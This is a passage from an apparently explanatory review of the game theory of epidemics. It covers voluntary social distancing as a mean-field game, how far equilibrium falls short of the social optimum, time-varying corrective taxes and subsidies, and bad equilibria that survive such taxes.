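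The students also had a printed table of the exact risks, which parents deciding about a real vaccine do not have. Lim and Zhang warn that framing, social norms and emotion can strongly affect preventive behaviour outside the laboratory. Field trials of payments for vaccination test the effect of a subsidy more directly.

Another version of the experiment tested the effect of the shape of the risk curve. In Bauch and Earn's formula, the risk stays high until coverage is near the threshold and then drops sharply. With an R0 of 4 and half of the population vaccinated, it is still 50 percent. Lim and Zhang replaced this curve with a straight line between the same end points, which lowers the risk at that coverage to 25 percent, and ran the game again with a loss of 16. Free riding was now safer, and the theory predicted that the average number of shields would drop from 5.4 to 4. Students did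 buy significantly fewer, and their groups reached herd immunity significantly less often. The steep fall in risk near the threshold makes the last doses expensive to obtain from a monopolist, but it also keeps people vaccinating until coverage is close to the threshold.

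## Social distancing without government: how far equilibrium falls short

A parent decides about a vaccine once, but people decide every day how much to go out, and today's best choice depends on how the epidemic will develop. Someone who expects to catch the disease next month anyway has less reason to avoid it this week. Reluga's *Game theory of social distancing in response to an epidemic* (2010) was an early treatment of this as a game played over time. Each player picks a schedule of precautions, and everyone's schedules together determine how common the infection is. Reluga and others solved such games by computer. In *Understanding Nash epidemics* (2025), Schnyder, Molina and colleagues solved one version exactly, which makes it easier to see why equilibrium falls short.

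### The distancing game

The model is the SIR model, with the average length of an infection as the unit of time. Average activity, k, is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible. In normal life k equals R0, and it falls when people stay in.

One person chooses her own activity, κ, which may differ from the average. While she is susceptible, she catches the disease at the rate κ × i, where i is the share of people who are infectious. Her utility over the epidemic is

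U = −∫ [α × (probability that she is infectious) + (κ − R0)²] dt

The first term is the loss from infection, which totals α per infection, including the risk of death. The second is the loss from distancing, which is small for the first outings she gives up and grows with the square of the reduction. Total isolation for one infectious period is a loss of R0², or 16 if R0 is 4. With that R0, an infection with an α of 160 is as bad as ten infectious periods of total isolation.

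Two assumptions make the exact solution possible. The first is that people do not know whether they are susceptible, infectious or recovered, so everyone distances equally and bears the burden of doing so. The second is that a susceptible person's risk depends on her own activity and on prevalence, but not on how active infectious people are. The second assumption removes the static externality that Garibaldi and colleagues described, so any gap between equilibrium and optimum must come from the effect of today's infections on the future.

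This is a mean-field game, a game with so many players that each responds to the average behaviour and cannot alter it alone. Its equilibrium is a fixed point, and the search for it starts with a guess about average activity on every day of the epidemic. The SIR equations give the path of prevalence that would follow, and one person's best response to that path is a new schedule of activity. If the new schedule matches the guess, nobody wants to deviate, and the guess is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the new schedule can serve as the next guess. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, by Plank and colleagues, uses this procedure numerically, moving only part of the way towards each new schedule so that the guesses converge.

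Schnyder and colleagues could skip the repeated guessing because the shadow values in their model are simple. A shadow value is the expected future utility of being in a given health state. Leaving aside the distancing costs, which are the same in every state, an infectious person can expect to lose α whatever she does:

v_i = −α

A susceptible person may still catch the disease later. If s is the susceptible share now and s_f is the share who will never catch it, her chance of later infection is (s − s_f)/s, so

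v_s = −α(s − s_f)/s

By avoiding infection today, she gains the difference between the two, α × s_f/s. This is less than α because she may still be infected later. If half the population is still susceptible and a tenth of the population will never be infected, avoiding infection now is worth a fifth of α.

Since she does not know her own state, she multiplies this gain by s, the chance that she is still susceptible. Lowering her activity slightly then saves α × s_f × i at the margin and costs 2(R0 − κ). Her best choice makes the two equal, and in equilibrium everyone makes the same choice:

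k = R0 − (α × s_f/2) × i

People reduce their activity in proportion to the cost of infection and to the number of people currently infectious. Schnyder and colleagues suggest that a government could announce this as a rule of thumb, which people could follow without solving any equations. However, the rule requires some foresight, because it depends on s_f, which describes how the epidemic will end, as well as on today's prevalence.

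### When people start to distance

Suppose R0 is 4. If nobody distances, 40 percent of the population is infectious at the peak and 98 percent eventually catch the disease. The herd immunity threshold is 75 percent, so 23 percent of the population catch it after infections have started to decline. Distancing can prevent these excess cases, but it cannot keep total infections below the threshold for good, because the model assumes no vaccine will arrive and people eventually return to normal life.

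When infection is very costly, the solution is close to two simple approximations:

peak prevalence ≈ 2R0(R0 − 1)/α

excess cases ≈ 2R0²/α

With an R0 of 4, the formulas for the peak and excess cases are 24/α and 32/α, so doubling the cost of infection, α, halves both. These are only approximations, even for serious diseases. At an α of 400, they give a peak of 6 percent and excess cases of 8 percent, whereas the exact solution gives about 8 percent and 7 percent.

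The approximations also indicate how bad a disease must be before people respond much. The formula for the peak reaches the no-response value of 40 percent at an α of about 59, and the formula for excess cases reaches 23 percent at about 139. These costs are equivalent to 3.7 and 8.7 infectious periods of total isolation. Below 59, people hardly change their behaviour. Between the two values, they distance briefly around the peak, which lowers it visibly but barely changes the total number of cases. Above 139, they distance for long enough to prevent many infections. The change is gradual, and the two values mark roughly where it happens.

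### What the planner counts

The planner uses the same decision rule as the individual:

k = R0 − ½(v_s − v_i) × s × i

The difference lies in the shadow values. An individual takes the path of prevalence as given, because she cannot affect it. The planner's choices change prevalence, so an infectious person matters partly for what she does to others. In both problems the value of being susceptible follows

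dv_s/dt = (v_s − v_i) × k × i

but the equations for the value of being infectious differ:

individual: dv_i/dt = α + v_i

planner: dv_i/dt = α + v_i + (v_s − v_i) × k × s

The extra term accounts for the infections that a case causes. An infectious person infects k × s others per infectious period, and moving each of them from the susceptible state to the infectious one causes a loss of v_s − v_i. The equation also includes the infections that these new cases cause, because the planner's v_i already reflects everything that follows from a case.

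Late in the epidemic, the effect of this term is easy to calculate. Activity is back to normal and each case infects R0 × s_f others, a number below 1. The chain of infections adds up to

v_i = −α/(1 − R0 × s_f)

If each case infects 0.8 others, it leads to a chain of four further cases, as described in the first section. The planner counts all five cases, and so treats a case as five times as harmful as the infected person does.

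At the start of the epidemic, the planner puts a lower value on preventing a case than the individual does. With an R0 of 4 and an α of 400, avoiding infection on the first day is worth about 71 to a person in equilibrium, but only about 11 to the planner. Three quarters of the population must catch the disease before it can die out, so if one person avoids it early, somebody else will probably catch it later. The extra term lowers the value of being infectious, but the planner also puts a low value on being susceptible, and early on the two values nearly cancel out.

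The planner therefore has people distance less than they would choose to at the beginning and much more towards the end. A tax meant to close the gap would also have to change over the course of the epidemic.

### Is equilibrium close to the optimum?

Schnyder and colleagues remark that equilibrium behaviour is "relatively close" to the optimum. They did not calculate the optimum, but the planner's equations above make it possible to check. These are the results for an R0 of 4 and an α of 400, with losses per person as multiples of α:

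| | No response | Nash equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious at the peak | 40% | 8% | 23% |
| Ever infected | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Loss from infection | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Loss from distancing | 0 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Total loss | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Voluntary distancing prevents only about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the loss in equilibrium to the loss at the optimum, is about 1.08, while the same ratio for doing nothing is only 1.10. Both are close to 1 because at least 75 percent of people must be infected, which makes most of the loss unavoidable.

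In equilibrium, people also lose more from distancing than they would under the planner, yet more of them become infected. They hold prevalence down early, which prolongs the epidemic, and then relax while it can still cause many excess cases. The planner lets infections rise to a much higher peak, then restrains activity as the population approaches the herd immunity threshold, which keeps excess cases low.

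The gap widens for still more dangerous diseases. As α grows, total loss approaches 0.95 × α in equilibrium and 0.75 × α under the planner, so the price of anarchy approaches 1.27. The planner's limit is the loss from infecting just enough people to reach the threshold, because the planner's distancing losses become negligible compared with α. In equilibrium, when the loss from infection doubles, people keep prevalence half as high, so the epidemic lasts about twice as long and they lose about twice as much from distancing.

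Schnyder and colleagues' remark fits less infectious diseases better. With an R0 of 2 and a very high cost of infection, the loss is 0.80 × α if nobody responds, 0.58 × α in equilibrium and 0.50 × α at the optimum, so voluntary distancing achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in loss.

The high peak in the optimal plan depends on assuming that an infection costs the same however many other people are ill. If hospitals can run out of beds, a peak of 23 percent would make each infection much worse. The plan also assumes that no vaccine is on the way. Keeping k at 1, which stops infections from growing, costs 9 per infectious period when R0 is 4. If a perfect vaccine were due within about 39 infectious periods, doing this until it arrived would cost less than the optimal plan.

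### The cost of anarchy in a COVID-19 model

Elie, Hubert and Turinici (2020), in *Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19*, compared the equilibrium with the optimum. In their model, people stop distancing once they are infected, and the cost of distancing rises without limit as contacts approach zero. They set R0 to 2 and the infectious period to ten days, with 1% of the population infectious at the start. They set the cost of infection to 300 times the cost of halving one's contacts for a day.

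| | No response | Nash equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | about 240 | 211.33 | 200.25 |
| Ever infected | 80% | about 60% | 55% |
| Days of distancing | 0 | 96 | 151 |

Elie and colleagues call the difference between the last two costs, 11.08, the "cost of anarchy". Their ratio, the price of anarchy, is 1.06. Voluntary distancing achieves about 72 percent of the possible saving, close to the three quarters in the previous model at the same R0, although the two models assume different distancing costs.

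The results on timing also agree. In equilibrium, fear of infection leads people to start distancing earlier than the planner would want, and they relax soon after the peak. The planner keeps contacts low for longer, so infections fall faster after the peak. When Elie and colleagues repeated the exercise with an incubation period, during which infected people cannot yet infect others, the optimum again had fewer total infections than the equilibrium but a higher peak.

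They also tried a version in which each person could distance only once, cutting contacts by 30 percent between two dates of her choice. The equilibrium cost fell slightly, from 211.33 to 210.78. Having fewer options can never help a single decision maker, but it can help a population in equilibrium if people used the lost options at one another's expense. Here the restriction prevented people from easing off gradually after the peak. The same restriction raised the planner's cost by about 2 percent.

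Elie and colleagues proved that their game has an equilibrium. They did not prove that it has only one, though their computer search reached the same equilibrium from every starting guess they tried.

### New Zealand costs

Plank and colleagues make the comparison in dollars, using costs from New Zealand's response to COVID-19. They use the squared form of contacts, so their model includes both the static and the dynamic externality. They estimate the cost of restrictions from Treasury figures for the country's alert levels. A person who cuts her activity by a share x loses 46x + 36x² New Zealand dollars a day, so complete isolation costs $82 a day.

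Two methods give similar estimates of the cost of an infection. The first adds up deaths, hospital stays and lost work, and gives about $6,500 to $12,400. The second works backwards from behaviour in South Korea, where an outbreak around the city of Daegu reduced employment by 2 to 3 percent for each additional infection per 1,000 people. If people there were already in a Nash equilibrium, balancing their own costs and risks as the model assumes, they behaved as though an infection cost $7,000 to $11,000.

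Plank and colleagues compared the equilibrium with the social optimum in six scenarios, with an R0 of 1.5 or 3 and an infection cost of $2,000, $6,000 or $12,000. In five of them, people reduced their activity less in equilibrium than in the optimum, and the total cost was higher. In the sixth, with an R0 of 3 and an infection cost of $2,000, people did not reduce their activity in either case.

In that sixth case, the equilibrium formula shows why individuals don't cut back. With no response, 94 percent of people eventually catch the disease, so a person who avoids infection today has only a small chance of escaping it altogether. Even at the peak, when 30 percent of the population is infectious, her first reduction in activity would save her only about $21 a day per unit of activity and cost her $46. The planner also does nothing, because when R0 is high, a small reduction in activity barely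 changes how many people catch the disease, and a large one costs more than it is worth for a mild disease.

More generally, the gap in total cost was small whenever the cost of infection was low, and Plank and colleagues conclude that the case for intervention is then relatively weak. A government that compares its policy with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour will overstate the benefit of intervening, because it credits the policy with precautions people would have taken anyway.

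In these scenarios the planner can only slow the epidemic. A government can also try to keep the disease out, which no individual can do by staying at home. Plank and colleagues model this as closed borders with occasional local lockdowns until a vaccine arrives. By their formula, elimination costs about $6,900 per person over 600 days when R0 is 3, however severe the disease is. If nobody responds to the epidemic and each infection costs $12,000, the cost is about $11,300 per person.

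Over that period, elimination or suppression was cheaper than even the best plan for slowing the epidemic if an infection cost more than about $8,500. The estimates for COVID-19 lie on both sides of this figure. For severe diseases, then, comparing equilibrium only with the best plan for slowing the epidemic can understate what coordination could achieve. How much it could achieve depends heavily on whether a country can control its borders and how soon it gets a vaccine.

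### When infectious people's behaviour matters too

The exact solution assumes that a susceptible person fully controls her own risk. In Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics*, transmission depends on the activity of both people who meet. An exponent x measures how strongly the susceptible person's activity affects transmission, and y does the same for the infectious person. In their main results the two add up to 1. The equilibrium rule keeps its form, but the response to prevalence is multiplied by x:

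k = R0 − x × (α × s_f/2) × i

(This uses the units above; the paper uses a different scale.) When x is 1, the rule is the same as before. When x is 0, nobody distances, because susceptible people cannot protect themselves and infectious people have no infection left to avoid. If both sides matter equally, x is 0.5, and a disease must be twice as costly as when x is 1 to provoke the same response. For an R0 of 4, the two crossover costs therefore rise from about 59 and 139 to about 119 and 278.

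The planner's problem does not change, because the planner adjusts both sides together. A weaker private motive can bring people closer to the optimum. With an R0 of 4 and an α of 400, lowering x from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of people who catch the disease from 82 to 91 percent, but the total loss falls from 0.96 × α to 0.94 × α. Schnyder and colleagues found the same pattern and explain that the extra infections prevented at a high x require relatively burdensome distancing. In this example, people with less control over their own risk waste less effort early in the epidemic.

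For some diseases the formula does not describe an equilibrium. With an R0 of 4 and a very high cost of infection, it describes one only if x is at least 2/3, which excludes the case where both sides matter equally. When x is below 1, each further cut in a person's activity reduces her risk by more than the last, so moderate distancing may be worse for her than withdrawing completely. Schnyder and colleagues could not establish what people would do instead.

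### When people know their health state

In the first model, recovered people keep staying in because they do not know they are immune. Olson and Reluga call such assumptions about costs and information "mathematically convenient but conceptually debatable". Schnyder and colleagues reply, in effect, that the assumptions suit infections that often cause no symptoms at first but can be very costly, such as HIV. They also report that computer solutions for people who know their state look broadly similar. The main difference is that distancing is strictest slightly after the peak, rather than exactly at it.

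Plank and colleagues let recovered people return to normal life in another version of their model. This reduced the average burden of distancing, so people distanced more, and the total cost came closer to the planner's. In some cases it was slightly lower, because the planner in the comparison still had to impose the same activity on everyone, including people who were already immune. A planner who could also distinguish immune people from everyone else would do at least as well as self-interested individuals.

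The result depends on how people behave while infectious. If they knew they were infectious and cared only about themselves, they would return to normal life at once. Plank and colleagues assume that infectious people stay as cautious as susceptible people. They give three reasons: many people transmit the disease before they notice symptoms, illness keeps some at home, and people may be more willing to protect others when the sacrifice lasts only a few days. They describe the last reason as more speculative. Better testing could therefore help, by letting immune people stop distancing needlessly, or do harm, by letting selfish people find out that they are infected and no longer need to protect themselves.

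### Contact networks

*Learning contact policies for SEIR epidemics on networks* (Wang, 2026) adds an incubation period to the distancing game and places it on a network, where people differ in how many others they meet. Each susceptible person chooses what share of her normal contact to keep. If the burden of isolation is the same for everyone, people with more contacts cut back by a larger share. Other things being equal, someone with 16 contacts keeps half as large a share as someone with 4. She still has twice as much contact in total, so the best-connected people remain the most exposed. If the burden of isolation grows in proportion to the number of contacts, people with more contacts no longer have this direct reason to cut back by a larger share.

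People can also act selfishly during the incubation period. In Wang's basic model, those who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious keep up full contact because they have no further infection to fear. They do the same even if they are slightly infectious, because each person ignores her own small contribution to the epidemic. They cut back only if the model includes a sense of responsibility or a penalty for contact. Wang also finds that when the incubation period is longer, susceptible people take precautions later, which can weaken their response and lead to a larger outbreak.

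### When company makes going out worthwhile

All these models assume that the pleasure of an outing does not depend on how many other people go out. In practice, a half-empty theatre or a deserted office is less attractive. McAdams included this effect in a 2020 model called Nash SIR and showed that the same disease in the same population can then have several equilibrium epidemics.

Suppose an evening out is worth 10 times the share of other people who go, the expected loss from infection is 4 times that share, and the ticket costs 1. If everyone else goes, going out yields 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, so each person goes. If nobody else goes, it yields −1, so each person stays at home. Both are Nash equilibria, but everyone prefers the first.

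If the epidemic gets worse and the infection loss rises from 4 to 12 times the share, staying at home becomes the only equilibrium. When the loss falls back to 4 times the share, people may still stay at home because nobody wants to be the first to return to an empty theatre. Going out could likewise persist as infections rise, until the loss reaches 9 times the share and the evening is no longer worth the ticket when everyone goes.

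When there are several equilibria, how far the outcome falls short of the optimum depends partly on what people expect one another to do. McAdams points out that a government can then influence an epidemic by coordinating expectations. In the theatre example, a widely believed announcement that everyone will return on a certain date would move people to the better equilibrium without any tax or subsidy.

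## A tax and subsidy schedule that moves behaviour to the optimum

Early in the epidemic, the planner in the distancing game wants people to be less cautious than they choose to be, and later more cautious, so no constant tax can bring their choices in line with the planner's. In *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity*, Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2022) calculated an incentive that varies during the epidemic, and concluded that taxes or subsidies on behaviour can "exactly align" people's decisions with the government's preferences.

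### The incentive and the response

The epidemic and the people are the same as before. Nobody knows her own health state, normal activity is R0, one person's activity is κ and the average is k. The government now adds a payment to each person's utility:

ε × (κ − R0)

Someone who keeps her activity at its normal level neither pays nor receives anything. A negative ε taxes activity above that level and subsidises activity below it, and a positive ε does the opposite. Suppose the normal level, R0, is 4. If ε is −2, a person who cuts her activity to 3 receives 2, and one who raises it to 5 pays 2. If ε is +2, the person at 3 pays 2. The government divides any surplus or deficit equally among the population.

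Each person takes the payment into account along with the burden of distancing and her risk of infection. The new equilibrium is

k = R0 − ½(v_s − v_i) × s × i + ½ε

where v_s and v_i are the private shadow values of being susceptible and infectious. Without the last term, this is the rule people follow when left alone.

The government chooses ε, not k, and has to anticipate how people will respond. At each moment its loss is

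α_g × i + (k − R0)² + γ × ε × (k − R0)

Here α_g is the loss the government attributes to an infection, which may differ from people's own α, and γ is the cost of public funds.

### How to find the schedule

The government is optimising over a population that is itself optimising, so the calculation has one search inside another:

1. Guess a value of ε for every moment of the epidemic.
2. Guess how active people will be under that schedule, and run the SIR equations forward from the first cases to find the path of prevalence.
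3. Work backwards from the end of the epidemic to find the private shadow values along that path, and use them to update people's activity. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until activity stops changing. This gives the equilibrium for the guessed schedule.
4. Work backwards again to find the government's shadow values, λ_s and λ_i. These measure what one more susceptible or infectious person adds to the government's objective.
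5. Calculate a new ε from both sets of shadow values and return to step 2. Stop when the schedule no longer changes.

Steps 3 and 4 run backwards because the benefit of avoiding an infection today depends on everything that happens afterwards.

### Why this is a corrective tax

If intervention costs nothing, the government shares people's preferences and nobody discounts the future, the best schedule is

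ε = s × i × [(v_s − v_i) − (λ_s − λ_i)]

The first difference in the brackets is what a person gains by avoiding infection, and the second is what society gains when she avoids it. The product s × i is the rate at which one more unit of activity infects a person who does not know whether she is still susceptible. So ε equals the harm to her from extra activity, which she already takes into account, minus the harm to society. When society loses more than she does, ε is negative and acts as a tax on activity equal to the difference, which is the marginal externality.

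Putting this ε into the equilibrium rule cancels the private shadow values and leaves

k = R0 − ½(λ_s − λ_i) × s × i

This is the planner's own rule. Schnyder and colleagues' computer solution confirms that costless incentives take the population to the optimum.

The incentive has to change over time for two reasons. It is proportional to prevalence, because an outing does no harm when nobody is infectious. The gap between private and social gains also changes, and even reverses. The planner's equations give the following schedule for an R0 of 4 and an α of 400:

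| Stage | Infectious now | Infected so far | Private gain from avoiding infection | Social gain | Incentive ε | Activity k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cases | near 0 | near 0 | 88 | 11 | near 0 | 4 |
| Growth | 14% | 20% | 110 | 16 | +10 | 3.1 |
| Peak | 23% | 46% | 160 | 34 | +16 | 1.9 |
| Change of sign | about 6% | 69% | 280 | 280 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Decline | 1.6% | 74% | 330 | 750 | −1.7 | 2.4 |
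| End | near 0 | 78% | 400 | over 3,000 | near 0 | 4 |

The government encourages activity until about 69 percent of people have caught the disease, well after the peak, and then discourages it much less strongly. When 23 percent of the population is infectious, people left to themselves would isolate completely, but the planner wants them to keep almost half of their normal activity. To achieve this, the government charges each person about 34 per infectious period for the activity they give up, more than twice the burden of total isolation, which is 16. The public would be very unlikely to accept such a charge at the height of an epidemic.

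Japan's policy in 2020 followed the same order, which Schnyder and colleagues find encouraging. The government promoted domestic tourism from July with its "Go To" campaign, and later replaced the campaign with measures to encourage distancing. This match is weak evidence, however, because the model's case for encouraging activity depends on having no vaccine until the epidemic is over and on letting 78 percent of the population catch the disease.

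In other models, the best order is reversed. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2025), in *A tractable model of epidemic control and equilibrium dynamics*, prove that the best policy in their model is to restrict activity first and stimulate it later. Their model differs in several ways, including a cure that may arrive at any time, which gives the government a reason to delay infections. A government that took its timing from the wrong model could subsidise activity when it should be discouraging it.

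### Subsidies for prevention and treatment

Rowthorn and Toxvaerd (2020), in *The Optimal Control of Infectious Diseases*, derive a similar result for a disease that people can catch repeatedly. In their model, people can pay for prevention, which lowers the risk of infection, or for treatment, which speeds up recovery. For the planner, prevention is worth more when the disease is common, because it removes a greater risk, and treatment is worth more when the disease is rare, because a cured person can expect to stay healthy for longer.

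They describe two ways to bring self-interested people to the optimum. The government can subsidise prevention and treatment, or it can tax people for as long as they are infected. Both subsidies depend on the same gap between private and social shadow values, multiplied by the rate at which the measure reduces infection. The gap cancels out when one subsidy is divided by the other:

prevention subsidy / treatment subsidy = (transmission rate × prevalence) / extra recovery rate from treatment

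If the transmission rate is 0.5 a day and treatment adds 0.25 to the daily recovery rate, the subsidy for prevention should be 20 percent of the subsidy for treatment when prevalence is 10 percent. When prevalence is 40 percent, it should be 80 percent.

Gersovitz and Hammer's advice to subsidise prevention and treatment at the same rate is compatible with this formula, because they measured subsidies as a share of the price, and the two shares are equal when the planner uses both measures only partially. But Rowthorn and Toxvaerd (2012), in *The Optimal Control of Infectious Diseases via Prevention and Treatment*, found that the planner never settles at partial use of both. In the long run the planner treats either everyone or nobody, and which is better can depend on how common the disease was initially. They also found that without a planner, long-run treatment is typically optimal, while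 prevention, if people use it at all, is too low.

The tax on infected people equals the expected damage an infected person does to society per unit of time. Schnyder and colleagues suggest a similar tax as an alternative to ε, which would make infection more costly and so give people a stronger reason to avoid it. Rowthorn and Toxvaerd warn that taxing the sick may be morally or politically untenable. Subsidies are also difficult in practice, because a government can pay for condoms but not easily for their use. The right subsidies change with prevalence in a complicated way, and simple schemes do not approximate them well.

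Rowthorn and Toxvaerd say that their schemes are "not Pigouvian", because they correct for more than the externality. A self-interested person takes the path of the epidemic as given, and because that path differs from the optimal one, she faces a different risk. The same is true in the distancing game, where avoiding the first day's infections is worth 71 to a person in the untaxed epidemic and 88 in the optimal one, because more people escape infection in the latter. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since these schemes fit the first section's definition of a corrective tax as the marginal externality at the optimum.

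### When intervention is costly

Schnyder and colleagues also calculated the best schedule when the cost of public funds is positive. With γ at 0.5, the government starts to encourage distancing earlier, and activity varies less over time. One likely reason is that a stronger reward also makes people distance more, so the total paid out rises faster than the reward, and several moderate rewards cost less than one large one. The peak of infections is lower than under costless intervention, but more people catch the disease in total.

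The cost term, γ × ε × (k − R0), is positive when the government pays people to be cautious and negative when it charges them for caution, so the revenue counts as a gain. This makes sense if the revenue replaces other taxes that do more damage, but not if the cost is the wages of clerks and inspectors, which the government has to pay whether it subsidises or taxes caution.

The sums transferred are large compared with the benefit. In the costless schedule above, each person pays about 70 in charges before ε changes sign and receives about 16 afterwards. The policy reduces the loss per person by about 28, so it would achieve nothing if a third of the money were lost during collection and payment.

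*Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing* (2020) uses a simpler cost, which the planner incurs for any change in people's contacts. When the cost is zero, the planner reaches the optimum, and as it rises, the best policy moves back towards the untaxed equilibrium. The study also notes that control matters most after the peak, when people start to relax, but that funding and support may be easier to get at the peak, when the disease has the public's attention.

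The procedure for finding ε may also miss the best policy when intervention is costly. People's private shadow values depend on future policy, so a government could influence behaviour today by announcing what it will do next month, but the government's part of the calculation treats those values as fixed. This causes no error when intervention is free, because the private values cancel out.

### Limited hospital capacity

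So far the loss from an infection has not depended on how many people are ill. Schnyder and colleagues also model a loss that rises from 100 to a higher maximum when prevalence passes a threshold, to represent full hospitals. Each case then worsens the treatment of everyone else who is ill, which is another externality the planner has to count.

Without government intervention, the peak of infections falls smoothly as the maximum loss rises, until it is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, this happens when the maximum loss is two to three times the basic loss. For smaller increases in the maximum loss, people distance even more than they would if infection always carried that loss, because they especially want to avoid falling ill while hospitals are full.

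The government's best policy instead changes abruptly. With a threshold of 1 percent, the calculation always produced two candidates, one that allows a high peak and ends the epidemic quickly, and one that uses more distancing to hold infections near the threshold for a long time. The high-peak policy is better at first, but as the maximum loss rises, the low-peak policy becomes better and the best peak drops suddenly.

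Near the switch, a small disagreement about the harm from infection leads to a completely different recommendation. Schnyder and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may have been close to this point, which might help explain why governments' policies differed so much. They base this on a rough calculation and decline to publish values for it, so it remains a conjecture. Choosing the wrong policy exactly at the switch would do little harm, because the two are equally good there, but a compromise with a medium-sized peak would be worse than either.

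The switch also depends on the cost of intervening. If intervention is free, the government switches to the low peak at a much smaller maximum loss than people would on their own. When γ is 0.5 and the maximum loss is high, intervention still prevents infections, but the total cost is about the same as without intervention. Adding hospital capacity reduces the total cost considerably, even without incentives. In April 2020, Japan had about 5 intensive care beds per 100,000 people, the United Kingdom 7 and Germany 34.

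### What the government has to know

To set ε, the government needs to know prevalence, the share of people still susceptible, the burden of distancing and the loss from infection. The shadow values depend on the rest of the epidemic, so the government also has to predict its course, and people have to believe the prediction. Small delays matter. If R0 is 4 and an infection lasts five days, prevalence initially grows by about 80 percent a day, so an incentive based on yesterday's figures would be little more than half the right size. Separately, the government must observe each person's activity.

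People may also know less than the model assumes. *The social value of information in times of epidemics* (Marlats, Ménager and Baril-Tremblay, 2026) studies people who are uncertain about the epidemic's characteristics and learn as it unfolds. Uncertainty can produce several peaks in prevalence, even where prevalence would fall steadily under full information. A schedule designed for fully informed people would then be wrong in both size and timing.

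A subsidy for one precaution can weaken another. *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination* (Avery, Chen and McAdams, 2024) models people who choose both how much to distance and whether to get vaccinated. In this model, a vaccine subsidy always reduces long-run prevalence, but a distancing subsidy can raise it, because people who are distancing have less reason to get vaccinated. The schedule for ε corrects only one precaution.

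The government and the public may also disagree about how bad infection is. Schnyder and colleagues show that if intervention is free, a government can achieve its own aims whatever people think of the disease. They add that ε must be larger when the two sides disagree more, but this does not always follow from the formula. Suppose the government puts the loss from infection at 400 while people act as if it were 100. In the example above, ε would then range from about +1.5 to −3.7, instead of from +16 to −1.7. The government wants a high peak, and people who are less afraid of infection need less encouragement to accept one.

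Whether such a policy makes people better off depends on why the two values differ. It may help if people underestimate the disease or find it harder to distance on their own. For example, Schnyder and colleagues note that a government can arrange remote work more easily than an individual employee can. But if 100 correctly measures how bad an infection is for people, the policy satisfies the government's preferences while making people worse off.

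Even with perfect information and shared preferences, the formula does not guarantee an equilibrium. It makes a person's marginal gain from changing her activity zero, but that gain is also zero where she is worst off. In this model, precautions reinforce one another over time. Avoiding infection today is worth more to someone who will also be careful next week, because she is less likely to catch the disease later.

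This matters in the example with an R0 of 4 and an α of 400. Suppose everyone else follows the optimal plan, and one person lowers her activity throughout by six times the share of people who are infectious. At the peak, her activity would be about 0.5 instead of 1.9. She would pay higher charges, but her expected loss would still fall by about 18, or 5 percent. She could also gain by being more active than the plan. The optimum therefore satisfies the formula but is not stable under this incentive. In the untaxed equilibrium for the same disease, a person could also gain about 2 percent from a similar change. A government could add a penalty that rises steeply as a person's activity moves above or below the target, but this would be close to ordering people how much to go out.

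### Bad equilibria that survive the tax

A corrective tax can also make the optimum an equilibrium and still leave another, much worse equilibrium. Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, prove this for a general model in which people decide whether to use something that harms everyone, such as a congested road. The tax equals the harm that one more user does at the current level of use. The optimum is the only equilibrium if this marginal harm rises with use, but there may be others if it falls.

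Marginal harm can fall in an epidemic, because one more outing adds little when most people are going to be infected anyway. Suppose an outing is worth 5 to each person and causes 10 of harm to the population if fewer than 80 percent of people go out, but 2 if more do. If everyone stays at home, a tax equal to this harm is 10, so nobody wants to go out, and the loss from missed outings is 5 per person. If everyone goes out, the tax is only 2, so everyone keeps going out, and the loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 per person. Both outcomes are equilibria under the same tax rule, and the tax is lower in the more harmful one.

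A government that knew all these numbers could fix the tax at 10, its value at the optimum, and only the good equilibrium would remain. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the government knows the harm but not how much people value the activity, and they compare taxes by their worst case. If the highest marginal harm is H times the lowest, the loss under the corrective tax can be up to H times the optimal loss. A constant tax, set at the geometric mean of the highest and lowest marginal harm, limits this ratio to the square root of H, and no other tax can guarantee a lower limit. If H is 100, the loss can be up to 100 times the optimal loss under the corrective tax and up to 10 times under the constant one. These limits are for the least favourable demand, so the actual ratios may be lower. In the example, where H is 5, the constant tax would be about 4.5, and everyone would go out.

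The empty theatre in the previous section has a similar problem, with a subsidy in place of a tax. Net of the infection risk, each visitor gives the others a benefit of 6 times the share of people who go, so the corrective subsidy is 6 when everyone goes. If the subsidy is based on actual attendance, it is zero when the theatre is empty, and people stay at home. A fixed subsidy larger than the ticket price of 1 would bring them back.

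Infection rates can differ greatly between equilibria of the same epidemic. McAdams, Song and Zou (2022), in *Equilibrium Social Activity during an Epidemic*, model a disease from which people never recover, such as untreatable tuberculosis. If the disease is severe enough, the epidemic has a single equilibrium path when the benefit of going out does not depend on others, but always has many when going out is more rewarding if others do it too. In one example, about 90 percent of people are infected in the steady state, but only about 20 percent are infected in the long run in other equilibria, where activity keeps rising and falling.

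The usual distancing game leaves out such social benefits, but Olson and Reluga point out that even for that game, few researchers have examined whether the equilibrium is unique. They take the first steps towards a complete proof of uniqueness for the case without recovery. Until uniqueness is proved for games that include the tax, showing that the optimum is one equilibrium does not establish that people will reach it.

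## Incentives when the government cannot see infection or effort

A government can only tax activity that it has a record of. It can tax train tickets and restaurant bills, but it cannot count the friends who visit someone at home, and a tax on restaurants may only move dinners into private houses. *Incentives, lockdown, and testing* (Hubert, Mastrolia and colleagues, 2020) points out that contact-tracing apps could in principle record these private contacts, but only if everybody used them and the country tested on a massive scale. The apps also raise difficult privacy questions.

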